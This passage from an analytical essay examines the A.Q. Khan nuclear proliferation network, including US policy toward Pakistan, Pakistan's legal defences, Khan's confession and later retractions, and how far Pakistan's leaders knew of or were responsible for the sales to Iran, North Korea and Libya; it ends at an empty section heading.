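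The pardon was only one reason the risks of the trade looked small. Fitzpatrick told the 2007 hearing that Khan's associates abroad had received light sentences, and that in some countries the network had broken no law. The United States had not always helped foreign prosecutors. According to Albright, Swiss prosecutors asked it in 2005 for assistance in their case against Urs Tinner, his brother and his father, and a year later had not received even an acknowledgement.

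*Commission Pulls Its Punches But Delivers Useful Proliferation Recommendations* (Orton and Cirincione, 2004) reports that the 9/11 Commission recommended an international legal system under which any country could capture and prosecute smugglers. This remedy was aimed at smugglers rather than states. It might catch a middleman who travelled, but it could not reach Khan while Pakistan protected him. Critics who cared most about deterring traders could support such rules without penalising Pakistan, but those who wanted to deter governments needed further measures.

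### American demands on Iran and North Korea

Weiss told the 2006 hearing that nobody could stop the spread of nuclear weapons without rules "by which all must live". He thought that letting friends make such weapons while trying to stop everyone else was bound to fail eventually. He added in an article for the Arms Control Association that governments had never agreed on how to penalise a proliferator. On this view, American leniency towards Pakistan alongside demands on Iran looked like favouritism, though Pakistanis had their own complaints about double standards.

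Mike Pence, then a Republican congressman from Indiana, rejected this reasoning in 2007. He said the aim was to keep the worst weapons away from the worst leaders, and he counted Libya's disarmament as a success for that approach. He did not find nuclear technology alarming in itself, since Britain had nuclear weapons and posed no threat to the United States. Pakistan's legal position also differed from Iran's, because Pakistan had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), while Iran had joined and then hidden its purchases from inspectors.

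Pence's principle is a better defence of tolerating Pakistan's bomb than of tolerating its laboratory's exports, which went to some of the governments that worried him most. Still, the critics' claim is hard to test, because Iran and North Korea had their own reasons to resist American demands.

### The record of the 1980s

Weiss described the policy after 2001 as the old "blind eye" towards Pakistan, now justified by the war on terrorism instead of the Cold War. He recalled that American authorities arrested Nazir Ahmed Vaid in 1984 for trying to export krytrons, fast switches that can trigger a nuclear weapon. A rewritten indictment left out their nuclear use, and the government quietly deported Vaid three weeks after his conviction. Congress responded in 1985 with the Solarz Amendment, which barred aid to countries that smuggled nuclear goods out of the United States. When a Pakistani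 agent broke that law, Reagan imposed the penalty and immediately waived it.

Weiss saw the same pattern in the case of Asher Karni, a South African salesman whom American authorities arrested in 2004 for illegally shipping electronic triggers to Pakistan. The State Department refused to let investigators go there to question the buyer.

Richard Barlow, a former intelligence analyst, accused officials of doing much more than ignoring Pakistan's illegal purchases in the United States. He tracked those purchases after joining the CIA in 1985 and became convinced that State Department officials were warning suspects that they were about to be arrested. In 1987 the FBI arrested Arshad Pervez, a Pakistani-born Canadian who was trying to buy 25 tons of steel for centrifuges. At a closed congressional briefing, a more senior official avoided saying whether Pakistan had broken American export law.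 Barlow said the CIA knew of "scores" of attempts. By his account, senior CIA staff then harassed him until he resigned.

Barlow moved to the Defense Department in 1989, during a debate over selling Pakistan more F-16s. He concluded that Pakistan could use the planes to drop nuclear bombs. When a Pentagon official told Congress the opposite, Barlow asked his managers to correct the record, and within days he lost his job. The State Department's inspector general concluded that the dismissal was a reprisal, while the inspectors general of the CIA and the Defense Department found that the Pentagon had acted within its rights. A further investigation for Congress, completed in 1997, largely vindicated him.

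In 2013 Barlow said that if the government had broken up Pakistan's buying networks, Iran would have no nuclear programme and North Korea no uranium bomb. The timing gives his claim some support, since Khan's network made its first known offer to Iran in 1987, the year of the Pervez arrest. But by then Khan already had working centrifuges and many suppliers in Europe, so American prosecutions alone would probably not have stopped him. Barlow's evidence about secrecy is more useful to the critics' case. If officials had misled Congress in the 1980s to protect the alliance, Congress had good reason to want more than official assurances after 2004.

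Supporters of the administration pointed instead to the 1990 aid cut-off. Curtis argued that it had weakened Washington's influence in Pakistan and left lasting resentment, and that new conditions would make it harder for Musharraf to persuade his commanders that the United States was a reliable partner. Weiss's testimony partly supported her, because he said the cut-off had not slowed the network. Khan made his largest known sales, to Libya, after it began. The critics could answer that Washington had suspended aid because Pakistan had a bomb, so stopping Khan's exports would not have restored the aid.

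## Pakistan's case for handling the matter itself

Pakistan's government maintained that it did not owe the United States or the IAEA access to Khan. Musharraf gave most of the reasons at his press conference on 5 February 2004, and Munir Akram, Pakistan's ambassador to the United Nations, set out the legal ones that April. Pakistan had never joined the NPT, so it had broken no treaty, and pardoning a citizen was a sovereign act. Dawn reported that Musharraf complained that nobody made the same demands of the Europeans and other Asians who had also taken part in the trade. Nor did anyone ask to inspect the arsenals of India and Israel, which had also stayed outside the treaty. Finally, foreigners who questioned Khan might learn secrets about Pakistan's weapons.

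### What international law required

Under general rules drawn up by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, a state breaks international law when conduct attributable to it breaches an obligation that bound it at the time. The rules appear in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001).

Pakistan's claim that Khan acted without permission is weaker than it sounds as an argument about attribution. A state is responsible for what its officials do in their official capacity, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. Khan ran a state laboratory until March 2001 and sold some of its equipment. Pakistan could reply that Khan was acting for himself, since he took payment through a computer company in Dubai, and that he no longer ran the laboratory after March 2001.

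Pakistan's position on its legal obligations was much stronger. The NPT forbids its members to export enrichment equipment to countries without nuclear weapons unless the material the equipment processes is under IAEA safeguards, meaning inspections and accounting, but Pakistan was not a member. Pakistan also did not belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on common rules for nuclear exports. *Multilateral Nuclear Export Controls After the A.Q. Khan Network* (Blackford, 2005) describes the group as an informal arrangement that creates no international legal commitment.

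Pakistan probably wasn't responsible for helping Iran and Libya break their NPT obligations either, although both had joined the treaty and hidden their purchases from inspectors. Under the commission's articles, a state that knowingly helps another break the law is responsible only if the same act would have been unlawful for the helper, and Pakistan had no duty under the NPT to declare its enrichment plants.

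The UN Security Council can bind countries that have joined no relevant treaty, because all UN members must carry out its decisions. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, the Council unanimously adopted *Resolution 1172* (1998). The resolution "demands" that the two countries stop testing, but only "calls upon" them to confirm that they would not export weapons technology and to make commitments to that effect. The Council normally uses "calls upon" for requests. Asking Pakistan to make commitments also suggests that the Council did not think Pakistan was already bound. The request still mattered politically, since most of the deliveries to Libya came after it.

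The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 on 28 April 2004, twelve weeks after the pardon. It obliges every state to adopt and enforce laws that keep weapons of mass destruction, and the materials for them, out of private hands. Pakistan then had a seat on the Council and was due to take over its presidency in May. According to the Arms Control Association's *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Resolution on Denying Terrorists WMD*, American officials wanted the vote before then.

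Pakistan voted for Resolution 1540 after winning several changes. Akram (2004), in *Security Council Resolution on Non-Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, welcomed the word "henceforth" in the preamble because it showed the resolution was not retroactive. The Arms Control Association thought Pakistan clearly wanted protection from further demands over Khan. Legally the word added little, because an obligation does not normally apply to conduct that predates it. But the resolution did bind Pakistan from then on. If Khan's former colleagues had resumed selling in May 2004 and Pakistan had done nothing, it would have been in breach.

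Pakistan was therefore right that it had broken no treaty on nuclear exports, and probably right that its conduct before April 2004 had breached no other international rule. Pakistanis still use the argument. Modern Diplomacy's *The Case Against False Symmetry* (2026) contrasts Pakistan, which made no promises under the NPT, with Iran, which made them and hid a plant. But the argument does not address the critics' main demand, because the United States had no legal duty to give Pakistan aid or sell it F-16s and could withhold them even if Pakistan had broken no law.

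The claim about the pardon is limited in a similar way. No treaty required Pakistan to prosecute Khan, and Powell accepted that the decision was Pakistan's. But a pardon only protects someone from punishment under the pardoning country's law. Musharraf had to promise separately that Khan would not go to any other country for questioning, as VOA's *Musharraf Pardons Nuclear Scientist* (2004) reported. A pardon also makes questioning easier, because the person can discuss the offences it covers without fear of trial.

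### Foreign suppliers and other nuclear powers

Musharraf was right about the Europeans. The Carnegie Endowment (2006), summarising an investigation by the journalist Steve Coll, said most of the central figures were prosperous Westerners who exploited gaps in export law. Blackford also faulted Malaysia and South Africa for failing to enforce nuclear export controls properly. Khan later said Western firms had sold to "anyone who could pay", according to Time.

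But the foreign suppliers were mostly private businesses, and several governments investigated or prosecuted them, while the centrifuge designs and expertise came from Pakistan's state laboratory. Malaysia is the best comparison because it also investigated its own suspects. Its police published Tahir's account, whereas Pakistan kept Khan's written confession secret.

In Dawn's *Musharraf rejects N-site inspection* (2004), Musharraf asked whether any other nuclear power would let foreigners inspect its sensitive installations. This was a fair objection to demands for UN supervision of Pakistan's weapons programme, but a poor reason to refuse questions about exports, which had nothing to do with whether Pakistan should have the bomb. Investigators had not traced any comparable sales operation to India or Israel, so Washington's treatment of those countries does not show how it would have responded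 to one.

Pakistan's complaint about India became stronger in 2008, when the Nuclear Suppliers Group opened civilian nuclear trade to India but not to Pakistan. A more recent commentary in The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper, accuses Washington of overlooking India's own proliferation record because it wants India's help against China.

### The risk to Pakistan's own weapons

Khan knew how Pakistan enriched uranium and which foreign companies supplied it, and Pakistan still used some of those suppliers. Even an interviewer interested only in Iran could hardly avoid learning about Pakistan, because KRL had developed the machines that Iran bought. Akram told the Security Council that Pakistan would share no technical, military or political information that harmed its national security programmes or interests.

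This was a good reason to restrict the questions, but Pakistan refused interviews altogether. It could have allowed them with its own officials present and some subjects off limits. It was willing to share sensitive information when it controlled the terms. Kerr and Nikitin report that Pakistan answered written questions from the IAEA and helped the agency investigate Iran. Musharraf also told a journalist that he had given American officials some insight into how Pakistan commanded and guarded its weapons.

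Musharraf's remarks suggest that he was protecting more than technical secrets. He told Pakistani journalists that if they implicated the government or army, the UN would impose sanctions and then press Pakistan to join the NPT and give up its weapons. He asked whether, even if the state had been involved, it would serve the national interest "to shout about it from the roof-top." His fear had some basis, since the United States had penalized Pakistan so often. But the same reasoning would justify secrecy whether Khan had acted alone or under orders.

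### Khan's standing and the charge of a cover-up

For three decades Pakistanis had watched Khan receive medals on television, and many did not believe his confession. Newsline (2004) reported that both Islamic groups and the two main liberal opposition parties accused Musharraf of using Khan as a scapegoat. In the magazine's view, the pardon had calmed public protest.

Critics in Pakistan disagreed about what Khan had done. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Pakistan and its proliferator*, the brother of a detained aide said the generals had controlled everything. Farhatullah Babar of the Pakistan Peoples Party asked what the security services had been doing if Khan had acted alone. An official close to the inquiry said Khan had named two former army chiefs as having authorised the sales. Musharraf replied that investigators had questioned both men and found no evidence against them.

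Musharraf answered Babar's question by citing the nuclear programme's secrecy. He said that between 1988 and 1999 only the president, the army chief and Khan knew about its affairs, and that the brigadier posted at KRL reported to Khan and could not have stopped him from taking something out. Musharraf agreed that the intelligence agencies should have looked into Khan's lavish spending, but said they had to ignore it because Pakistan was itself buying on the black market. He said greed motivated Khan, but would not explain why Khan had claimed to have acted "in good faith".

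This account plausibly explains how Khan escaped supervision, but it is less useful as a defence of the state, because it means that successive presidents and army chiefs knew of a secret purchasing operation and left the man who ran it unsupervised.

Musharraf kept to the story of a rogue scientist in his memoir, *In the Line of Fire* (2006), but he wrote that Khan had sent North Korea nearly two dozen P-1 and P-2 centrifuges, a far more specific admission than Pakistan had made in 2004. He also wrote that CIA director George Tenet had shown him drawings of a Pakistani centrifuge in September 2003, a month before the date Musharraf had first given for receiving evidence.

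### Confinement, retraction and release

After the pardon, Khan lived under house arrest in Islamabad. In May 2008, with Musharraf's power fading, he told The Guardian that the confession was not his own and that someone had "handed" it to him. He also refused to talk to the IAEA, saying "I am under no obligation" because Pakistan had not signed the NPT and he had broken no international law, according to the interview as reprinted in India Environment Portal's *A. Q. Khan denies selling nuclear technology*. He denied selling nuclear secrets or making money from them, but AP's *Pakistani nuclear scientist says he was forced to confess* (2008) noted that he did not deny that Pakistan had passed them on.

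Khan's story kept changing. In June 2008 he said that he had only introduced Iran and Libya to Western businesses, according to Dawn's *Dr Khan says European businesses provided N-technology to Iran, Libya* (2008). By about July, according to Arms Control Wonk (2010), he was accusing Musharraf, the army and military intelligence of involvement. Physics Today's *Khan cites help given to Iran* (2009) describes a television interview in which he boasted that he and other senior officials had guided Iran to suppliers. The retractions do not prove that the state was involved, because Khan had an obvious interest in spreading the blame, but they left Pakistan relying on a confession he had disowned.

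The courts relaxed Khan's confinement in stages. In July 2008 the Islamabad High Court let him see relatives and travel within Pakistan after security clearance, but barred him from speaking about proliferation. On 6 February 2009 it declared him a "free citizen", subject to a secret annex. The Arms Control Association's *Abdul Qadeer Khan Freed From House Arrest* reported that the court had found the smuggling charges unproved. However, the one-page order described in Dawn's *Court orders release of Dr A.Q. Khan* (2009) looks more like a settlement, because it rested on terms the government had offered and Khan's lawyer accepted.

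Barack Obama had been president for less than three weeks when his spokesman asked for assurances that Khan would not return to proliferation. Secretary of State Hillary Clinton said she was "very much concerned". Howard Berman, the Democratic chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, warned that Congress would consider the release when it next reviewed aid. Dawn's *Dr Khan's release irks West* (2009) reports that Britain went further and asked Pakistan to let the IAEA question Khan. Days later Richard Holbrooke, the American envoy, met Pakistan's leaders but reportedly did not raise the matter, according to Democracy Now!'s *Pakistan Releases Nuclear Scientist AQ Khan* (2009).

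Khan's freedom remained limited. When he complained to the Lahore High Court, a government lawyer replied that Khan had met 216 people in two months, Deccan Herald reported, but the judge ordered Khan not to make statements on nuclear matters. Years later, he told the same court that guards had confined him to his home for the previous three or four years. The court rejected his plea in September 2019 for lack of jurisdiction, and he appealed to the Supreme Court. The government said the restrictions were for his protection, but keeping him safe would not normally require banning him from discussing his past. Khan died in October 2021, aged 85. *The Passing of a Nuclear Proliferator Par Excellence* (Casey-Maslen, 2021) notes that Pakistan never let Western investigators question him.

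### The reforms

Pakistani officials argued that preventing another Khan mattered more than reopening the case. They pointed first to the National Command Authority, which Pakistan set up in February 2000 to put the nuclear programme under central control. Musharraf said in 2004 that the programme had been "fully secured" since the Authority was created. That cannot be right, because Libya received its sample P-2 centrifuges and the weapon documents after February 2000.

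The second major reform was an export control law, which the cabinet approved a week after the vote on Resolution 1540 and parliament passed in September 2004. Lin's *The AQ Khan Revelations and Subsequent Changes to Pakistani Export Controls* identifies a large loophole in Pakistan's existing export rules, which automatically exempted agencies under the Defence Ministry. The new law carried up to 14 years in prison, a fine of 5 million rupees (about $86,500) and the loss of all property. The Arms Control Association's *Pakistan Introduces Export Control Bill* says the law would apply to all Pakistani citizens and to anyone on Pakistani territory. The foreign minister said it would not apply retroactively to Khan.

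In October 2005 Pakistan published lists of controlled goods, including those on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's lists. Exporters must also notify the government if they suspect that an unlisted item is meant for a nuclear weapon. This "catch-all" rule addresses the kind of gap in control lists that Khan's buyers had exploited in Europe. Pakistan also created a licensing division and an oversight board.

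In a 2011 assessment for Congress, Kerr and Nikitin found that Pakistan seemed to be trying harder to prevent proliferation, but that it was not yet clear how well its efforts had worked. They also noted that Khan had made his sales as a government official, so the sales did not necessarily show a failure of export controls. Better export licensing would not have stopped a laboratory director whom nobody dared to search. Stricter vetting and supervision of scientists were more relevant, and Pakistani officials admitted in 2007 that they had more to do to control nuclear expertise.

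American officials repeatedly said that Pakistan's weapons were secure, but they were mainly judging the risk of theft. Admiral Michael Mullen, the top American military officer, conceded that "we're limited in what we actually know". Officials also offered some reassurance about proliferation. In 2009 Clinton said that there was no evidence of Pakistan passing nuclear weapons or advice to North Korea, and a year later a State Department official called Khan's network "basically defunct".

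More recent praise is narrower. In November 2026 Pakistan hosted an IAEA meeting on nuclear security training and technical cooperation, with participants from 49 countries. An agency official thanked Pakistan for its long partnership, according to a Foreign Office account in The Express Tribune's *Pakistan reaffirms commitment to global nuclear security cooperation* (2026). The meeting was not an audit of Pakistan's export controls or its supervision of weapons scientists.

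## How much the Pakistani state knew, and whether it was responsible

Musharraf said that Khan had acted alone, and Khan later said that he had not. There are four possible accounts of the Pakistani state's part in the sales:

- State policy: the people who controlled the nuclear programme decided together to supply a country, and Khan carried out their decision.
- Approval by some leaders: a president, prime minister, army chief or other senior official agreed to a transfer, but the leadership as a whole did not.
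- Toleration: senior leaders knew of a transfer, or had good reason to suspect one, and did not stop it.
- Ignorance: no senior leader knew of the transfer or had good reason to suspect it.

How much the Pakistani state knew about Khan's dealings, and whether it was responsible for them, may differ between Iran, North Korea and Libya, and from year to year. From Zia's death in August 1988 until Musharraf's coup in October 1999, the president, the prime minister and the army chief shared power and often undermined one another. Khan could have had one leader's approval while the other two knew nothing.

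Khan also had unusual freedom to act without anyone's approval. The 2007 International Institute for Strategic Studies dossier that Fitzpatrick edited describes how this came about in its chapter on exports, which the blogger Muhammad Tahir (2009) reposted as *A.Q. Khan and onward proliferation from Pakistan*. The chapter says that Zulfikar Ali Bhutto set up a small office to solve the laboratories' problems but not to regulate them. Zia then increased secrecy to keep out foreign spies, which also hid KRL from the rest of the government. Khan had import and export privileges that no other Pakistani organisation had, and only the president could question a shipment. For more than two decades nobody checked his foreign travel. These arrangements make a claim of ignorance by the state more believable than it would be in most countries, though Pakistan's leaders had chosen them.

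### Iran

Iran first asked Pakistan's government for nuclear technology through official channels in the mid-1980s. According to President Zia's aides, he told his nuclear managers to "play around" with the Iranians but give them nothing substantial. In 1987 the two countries' atomic energy commissions signed an agreement on peaceful cooperation, under which Pakistan would train at least six Iranians. The same year, Khan's associates reportedly closed their first deal with Iran in Dubai, for $3 million. If the aides are right, that sale went against Zia's orders. But they had a reason to protect his reputation, and Khan may have thought the official agreement covered him.

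The case that Khan had approval from above centres on General Mirza Aslam Beg, who became army chief in August 1988. Beg wanted an alliance of Muslim countries, including Iran, in "strategic defiance" of the United States. Henry Rowen, then an assistant secretary of defense, met him in Pakistan in January 1990. Stanford APARC's *Pakistan threatened to give nukes to Iran, ex-officials say* reports that Rowen recalled Beg saying something like "we may be forced to share nuclear technology with Iran" if American support was inadequate. Rowen warned him that Pakistan would be "in deep trouble" if it gave Iran nuclear weapons. Rowen had no particular reason to think Beg was bluffing, but said the administration did little to follow up.

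Robert Oakley, the American ambassador in Islamabad, also said that Beg had made such a threat. Dawn reported in February 2004 that Beg called Rowen's account a "blatant lie" and described the allegations as a conspiracy to damage relations between Pakistan and Iran. The two Americans are more credible than most witnesses in this affair because neither was trying to escape blame for the sales. But Rowen was paraphrasing from memory 14 years later, and a threat to share technology does not prove that Beg had shared it. The threat also cannot explain all of the sales, because the first deal came before Beg became army chief and the deliveries of 500 sets of centrifuge components came after he retired in August 1991.

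In *Pakistan's Nuclear Exports*, the French analyst Bruno Tertrais (2006) cites several members of Nawaz Sharif's first government, who said that Beg had urged Sharif in 1991 to cooperate with Iran on a large scale and recalled Iranian offers of up to $12 billion. Beg denied carrying any such offer, telling *Dawn*, "I am not an idiot to carry such a message." The only payments on record are of about $3 million each, so either the politicians exaggerated or the talks concerned something much bigger than Khan's centrifuge parts.

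The talks may have produced an agreement. Several of the dossier's sources said that in 1991 Beg's successor, Asif Nawaz, agreed with Iran's leaders to exchange nuclear weapons technology for oil. According to Oakley, Sharif and President Ghulam Ishaq Khan then told Iran's president, Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani, that Pakistan would not carry out the deal. If so, the army was willing to help Iran but the civilian leaders refused, which is evidence that helping Iran was not state policy. Beg said that he, the president and the prime minister had decided during Benazir Bhutto's first government (1988–1990) not to pass nuclear technology to any country. Dawn's *Beg reveals decision on non-proliferation* reported his account in January 2004, when investigators were already questioning Khan's colleagues.

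Bhutto's role is also disputed. Two unnamed former officials said that in 1989 Rafsanjani asked her to consent to a deal Beg had started, and that she refused. Beg said the Iranians had approached her, not him, with an offer of $4 billion. Both versions imply that she knew of Iran's interest. Khan told investigators that her security adviser, Major General Imtiaz Ali, had encouraged the transfers. Pakistan's government publicly acknowledged that Ali and Zafar Niazi, the Bhutto family's dentist, had played a part. Both men were dead by then, and Musharraf's government had a political reason to implicate them because Bhutto was one of his main opponents.

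If one report is accurate, the president himself tolerated A.Q. Khan's activities. Tertrais writes that in 1989 Inter-Services Intelligence (ISI), Pakistan's main military intelligence service, told President Ghulam Ishaq Khan about suspicious activity by A.Q. Khan, and that the president simply told A.Q. Khan to be careful. A year later the president gave the United States a written assurance about Pakistan's nuclear exports.

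The dossier found no evidence that anyone clearly ordered Khan to supply Iran. It adds that the sales grew from 1994, after Beg, Ghulam Ishaq Khan and Bhutto had left power, which suggests that the network did not depend on them. But Bhutto had returned as prime minister in October 1993, so this argument holds only for the two men. The evidence best supports encouragement by Beg and toleration by others between 1988 and 1991. Evidence of either is much weaker for the larger sale that followed.

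### North Korea and the missile trade

Pakistan's government wanted ballistic missiles that could reach India, which gave it a reason to deal with North Korea. Bhutto visited Pyongyang in December 1993 and agreed on defence cooperation, and KRL ran the missile project that followed. Khan's dozen or so trips to North Korea therefore had an official purpose, as did the flights between the two countries. The trips and flights don't show that Pakistan's leaders knew he was also supplying centrifuges, but they gave the leaders many chances to find out.

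Bhutto, like Musharraf, denied the suspected swap of centrifuges for missiles and insisted that Pakistan had paid for the missiles with money. The denials and the suspicion may both be partly true. The missile purchases seem to have begun several years before the centrifuge transfers, so a swap was probably not part of the original deal. But by 1996 Pakistan was short of foreign currency and behind on its payments, and a former aide to North Korea's late leader, Kim Il-sung, said the two countries agreed to an exchange that summer.

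Khan offered his own explanation through Simon Henderson, a former British journalist, who gave The Washington Post a letter and several of Khan's written statements. North Korean Economy Watch's *A.Q. Kahn claims Pakistan military sold nuclear technology to the DPRK* reprints much of the Post's July 2011 story. The letter, dated 15 July 1998, is apparently signed by Jon Byong Ho, who ran North Korea's arms trade. It says that General Jehangir Karamat, then Pakistan's army chief, had received $3 million, and that Lieutenant General Zulfiqar Khan had received $500,000 and three sets of diamonds and rubies. It asks Khan to hand over "the agreed documents, components, etc." so that a plane delivering missile parts could carry them back to North Korea.

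Khan said in his statements that the payments began in 1996 with a dispute over Pakistan's delay in paying for the missiles. He said North Korea's representative, General Kang Tae Yun, gave him $500,000 in cash to speed up Pakistan's payment, and that he delivered it to Karamat, who said it was for secret army funds. Karamat then asked for more, and Kang offered another $2.5 million in return for help with enrichment. Khan said he carried that to Karamat too, some of it in a carton with fruit on top.

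Karamat called the allegations malicious and false, and Zulfiqar Khan called the letter a fabrication. Pakistani officials said they had found no trace of the money in Karamat's accounts. A senior Pakistani official pointed out that the letter had no official letterhead or seal. But Olli Heinonen, who had led the IAEA's investigation of Khan, said that North Korean letters typically lacked a letterhead, and that he had heard similar stories from senior Pakistanis about payments. American government experts thought the signature looked authentic and the contents matched what they knew.

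An unnamed specialist quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Memo from Jon Byong Ho* (2011) also judged the letter genuine, partly because it contains details that Khan would not have invented. The letter portrays him as the main organiser of the North Korean trade, though he had been blaming foreign suppliers. It also describes the ISI as obstructing the trade and trying to kill Kang, which does not fit Khan's claim that the ISI was his partner. The specialist thought the plane suggested a swap, since it carried missile parts one way and nuclear goods the other, and that the jewels suggested bribes for two officers, not a payment to the state.

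Even if the letter is genuine, it does not prove that the generals took the money. Khan said he carried all the cash from the North Koreans to Karamat himself, so they would have depended largely on his word that it was delivered. If he kept it, Jon could have written the same letter in good faith. If Karamat did receive it, that would mean some leaders approved, though the army as an institution would be more involved if the money went to secret army funds than if it was a personal bribe.

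Khan's statements deserve more suspicion than the letter. In *AQ Khan Documents* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011), Jeffrey Lewis, the site's founder, examined a North Korean claim, repeated by Khan, that the Soviet Union gave North Korea 200 kilograms of plutonium in the mid-1950s. Lewis calculated that this would have been about two-thirds of the plutonium the Soviet Union separated in 1955, and he found no hint of the transfer in histories based on Soviet archives. He concluded that Khan would say almost anything to avoid blame.

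There is better evidence that at least one prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, learned of the problem. American officials discovered the nuclear trade with North Korea in the late 1990s and asked Sharif to stop it. Strobe Talbott, then deputy secretary of state, later wrote that Sharif promised not to transfer nuclear weapons but refused to go further. After that Sharif could hardly claim ignorance, although he may not have had enough control over the army or KRL to stop the trade. Some of the transfers reportedly continued until 2002. In November 2010 North Korea showed a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, more than 1,000 centrifuges that resembled the P-2. His visit left little doubt that the country had an enrichment programme, but it could not show who in Pakistan had approved the help.

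### Libya

The Libyan deal looks most like private business. Libya could offer money, but Pakistan's government had no known interest in helping it build a bomb in the late 1990s. Khan's network took on making the components, assembling the centrifuges and running the plant, with workshops in Malaysia, Turkey, Europe and South Africa. Fitzpatrick (2007) judged in *Understanding Clandestine Nuclear Procurement Networks* that these sales were "almost exclusively private business transactions beyond state control". He put Khan's reported income from Libya at $100 million but told reporters he did not know what had happened to the money, according to Dawn.

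Libya probably helped pay for Pakistan's nuclear programme in the 1970s and asked for nuclear technology in return. This might suggest that the Pakistani state owed Libya a debt, but Zulfikar Ali Bhutto never promised the technology, and the army that overthrew and executed him had little reason to honour his dealings 20 years later. Tertrais thinks Khan may have seen his sales to Libya partly as repayment.

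Khan sold to Libya for private profit, but some of what he sold had come from the state. The weapon documents appear to describe a Chinese design from the 1960s that Pakistan had long been rumoured to possess. If Khan sold them as a private business, the state had failed to guard them.

### What Musharraf knew

Most of the Libyan deliveries came while Musharraf was in power. Yourish and D'Souza report that he told The New York Times he first heard in February 2000 of suspicions that Khan was sharing nuclear information. That was seven months before Libya received its sample P-2 centrifuges and nearly four years before Khan's confession.

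Musharraf looked into the suspicions about Khan. In the autumn of 2000 the ISI followed Khan to Dubai, and Musharraf asked him to explain himself. Khan complained about the surveillance, gave false excuses and kept travelling. He responded in much the same way when Musharraf questioned him about an aircraft that had landed at Zahedan, in Iran. Khan lost his post as head of KRL in March 2001 but stayed on as a government adviser and was still in touch with Libyan officials in 2002. Tertrais suggests that Musharraf let him travel because Pakistan's weapons programme still needed his foreign suppliers.

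By the definitions above, this is limited toleration rather than ignorance. It is limited because Musharraf may have suspected Khan of corruption or of passing on some information without imagining a factory in Malaysia. But after February 2000 he had good reason to find out what Khan was selling.

The Bush administration did not press Pakistan on what its leaders had known. In an answer that the Congressional Research Service called "carefully worded", Powell in December 2004 accepted Musharraf's statement that he had known nothing of Khan's activities. The service described the evidence of official involvement as largely circumstantial, but reported that most proliferation experts thought Khan must have had significant logistical help from people in the army and the nuclear establishment. American officials had also looked into reports that Karamat had sold nuclear equipment for cash, but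 they reached no conclusion because he denied it and they could not question Khan. The lack of proof against Pakistan's leaders is therefore weaker evidence of their innocence than it would be after a full investigation.

### What later studies concluded

Fitzpatrick wrote that Pakistan's complicity "ranged along a spectrum", with Khan's purchases for Pakistan's own programme, which the state authorised and paid for, at one end and the sales to Libya at the other. Tertrais reached a similar view. He found no consistent policy of exporting nuclear technology, but thought that most of Pakistan's leaders between 1988 and 1995 knew about the exports to Iran and that Beg and Ghulam Ishaq Khan encouraged them. He thought the dealings with North Korea might have been state policy, and that the sales to Libya and the offer to Iraq were probably Khan's own ventures.

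Hassan Abbas, a Pakistani-American scholar, was less critical of the government in a 2018 book. According to Naya Daur's *Civil-Military Tensions Create Enabling Environment for Nuclear Proliferation in Pakistan, Claims Study* (2018), he found that the network had been able to deceive Islamabad for years because the programme had no clear chain of command and little monitoring. In an excerpt in Quartz's *For Islam and against America*, Abbas also warned against generalising, arguing that even different stages of the dealings with one country need to be considered separately.

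All three studies depend heavily on people with something to hide. The dossier's account of Zia comes from his own officials, and its account of Bhutto from unnamed ones. *Pakistan's Nuclear Bomb*, a review in the London Review of Books, notes that Abbas drew on the recollections of former decision-makers. Tertrais relied largely on press reports, many based on leaks from Khan's interrogation. Former officials could protect themselves by blaming Khan or a political rival, and Khan could do the same by blaming them. The studies also share many of the same witnesses, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Their shared conclusion about Libya is the best supported, because it also rests on what inspectors learned from the Libyans about the equipment's origin.

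### Responsibility without knowledge

Under international law, Pakistan could be responsible for Khan's conduct even if no leader knew about it, because a state answers for officials who disobey orders while acting in their official capacity. The International Law Commission's articles apply this rule to every state organ, whatever its rank, and to bodies outside the government when they use governmental powers granted by law. Without the rule, a state could escape responsibility by showing that it had forbidden what its officials did.

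Official conduct can be hard to tell from private conduct. A classic example is the Caire case of 1929, in which Mexican officers demanded money from a French boarding-house owner and had him shot when he did not pay. A French-Mexican claims commission held Mexico responsible because the officers, although they wanted the money for themselves, had acted under cover of their rank and used the means it gave them.

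On this reasoning, Khan's profits do not make all his sales private. While he headed KRL, he supplied used centrifuges from a state laboratory, using export privileges that he had only because of his job. Those sales were probably attributable to Pakistan, whether or not Zia had forbidden them. After Khan retired, Buhary Tahir, a private businessman, ordered parts from a private Malaysian company, and Khan's remaining post as an adviser gave him no official power over either. The state would be responsible for those orders only if it had instructed, directed or controlled the people involved, and no evidence shows that it did. The weapon documents are harder to classify, because Khan probably had access to them through his official work but Libya received them after he had left KRL.

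Even if the sales counted as acts of the Pakistani state, that alone would not make Pakistan responsible, because it had joined no treaty that forbade them. A state can also be responsible for failing to stop private people, but only if it had a duty to stop them. Fitzpatrick (2007) told Congress in *Nuclear Black Markets* that Resolution 1540 was the first measure to make states responsible for what leaves their borders. That resolution came after the network's known sales.

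Critics of Pakistan could invoke a more general rule from the Corfu Channel case of 1949, that no state may knowingly let its territory be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. In that case, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn British warships about mines that it must have known were in its waters. Under this rule, the leaders' knowledge would matter a great deal, and the evidence that they tolerated the network would count against Pakistan. But the critics would still have to show that selling centrifuges violated another state's rights, and before 2004 no generally accepted rule made such sales a violation.

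Pakistan's legal position was therefore much the same whether the state had ordered the sales or overlooked them. The difference mattered more to American policy, because Washington could decide how much aid a negligent or complicit partner deserved, and American sanctions law had its own tests of what a government had to know or do for sanctions to apply.

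## What was lost because no outsider could question Khan

Only Pakistani officials ever questioned Khan about his sales. The United States and the IAEA had only the answers that Pakistan's government relayed. This arrangement grew out of a US request, made on the day Khan was pardoned, that Pakistan share its findings. How much was lost depends on whether the United States could have obtained more, and on what Khan knew that nobody else could supply.

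### Requests and refusals

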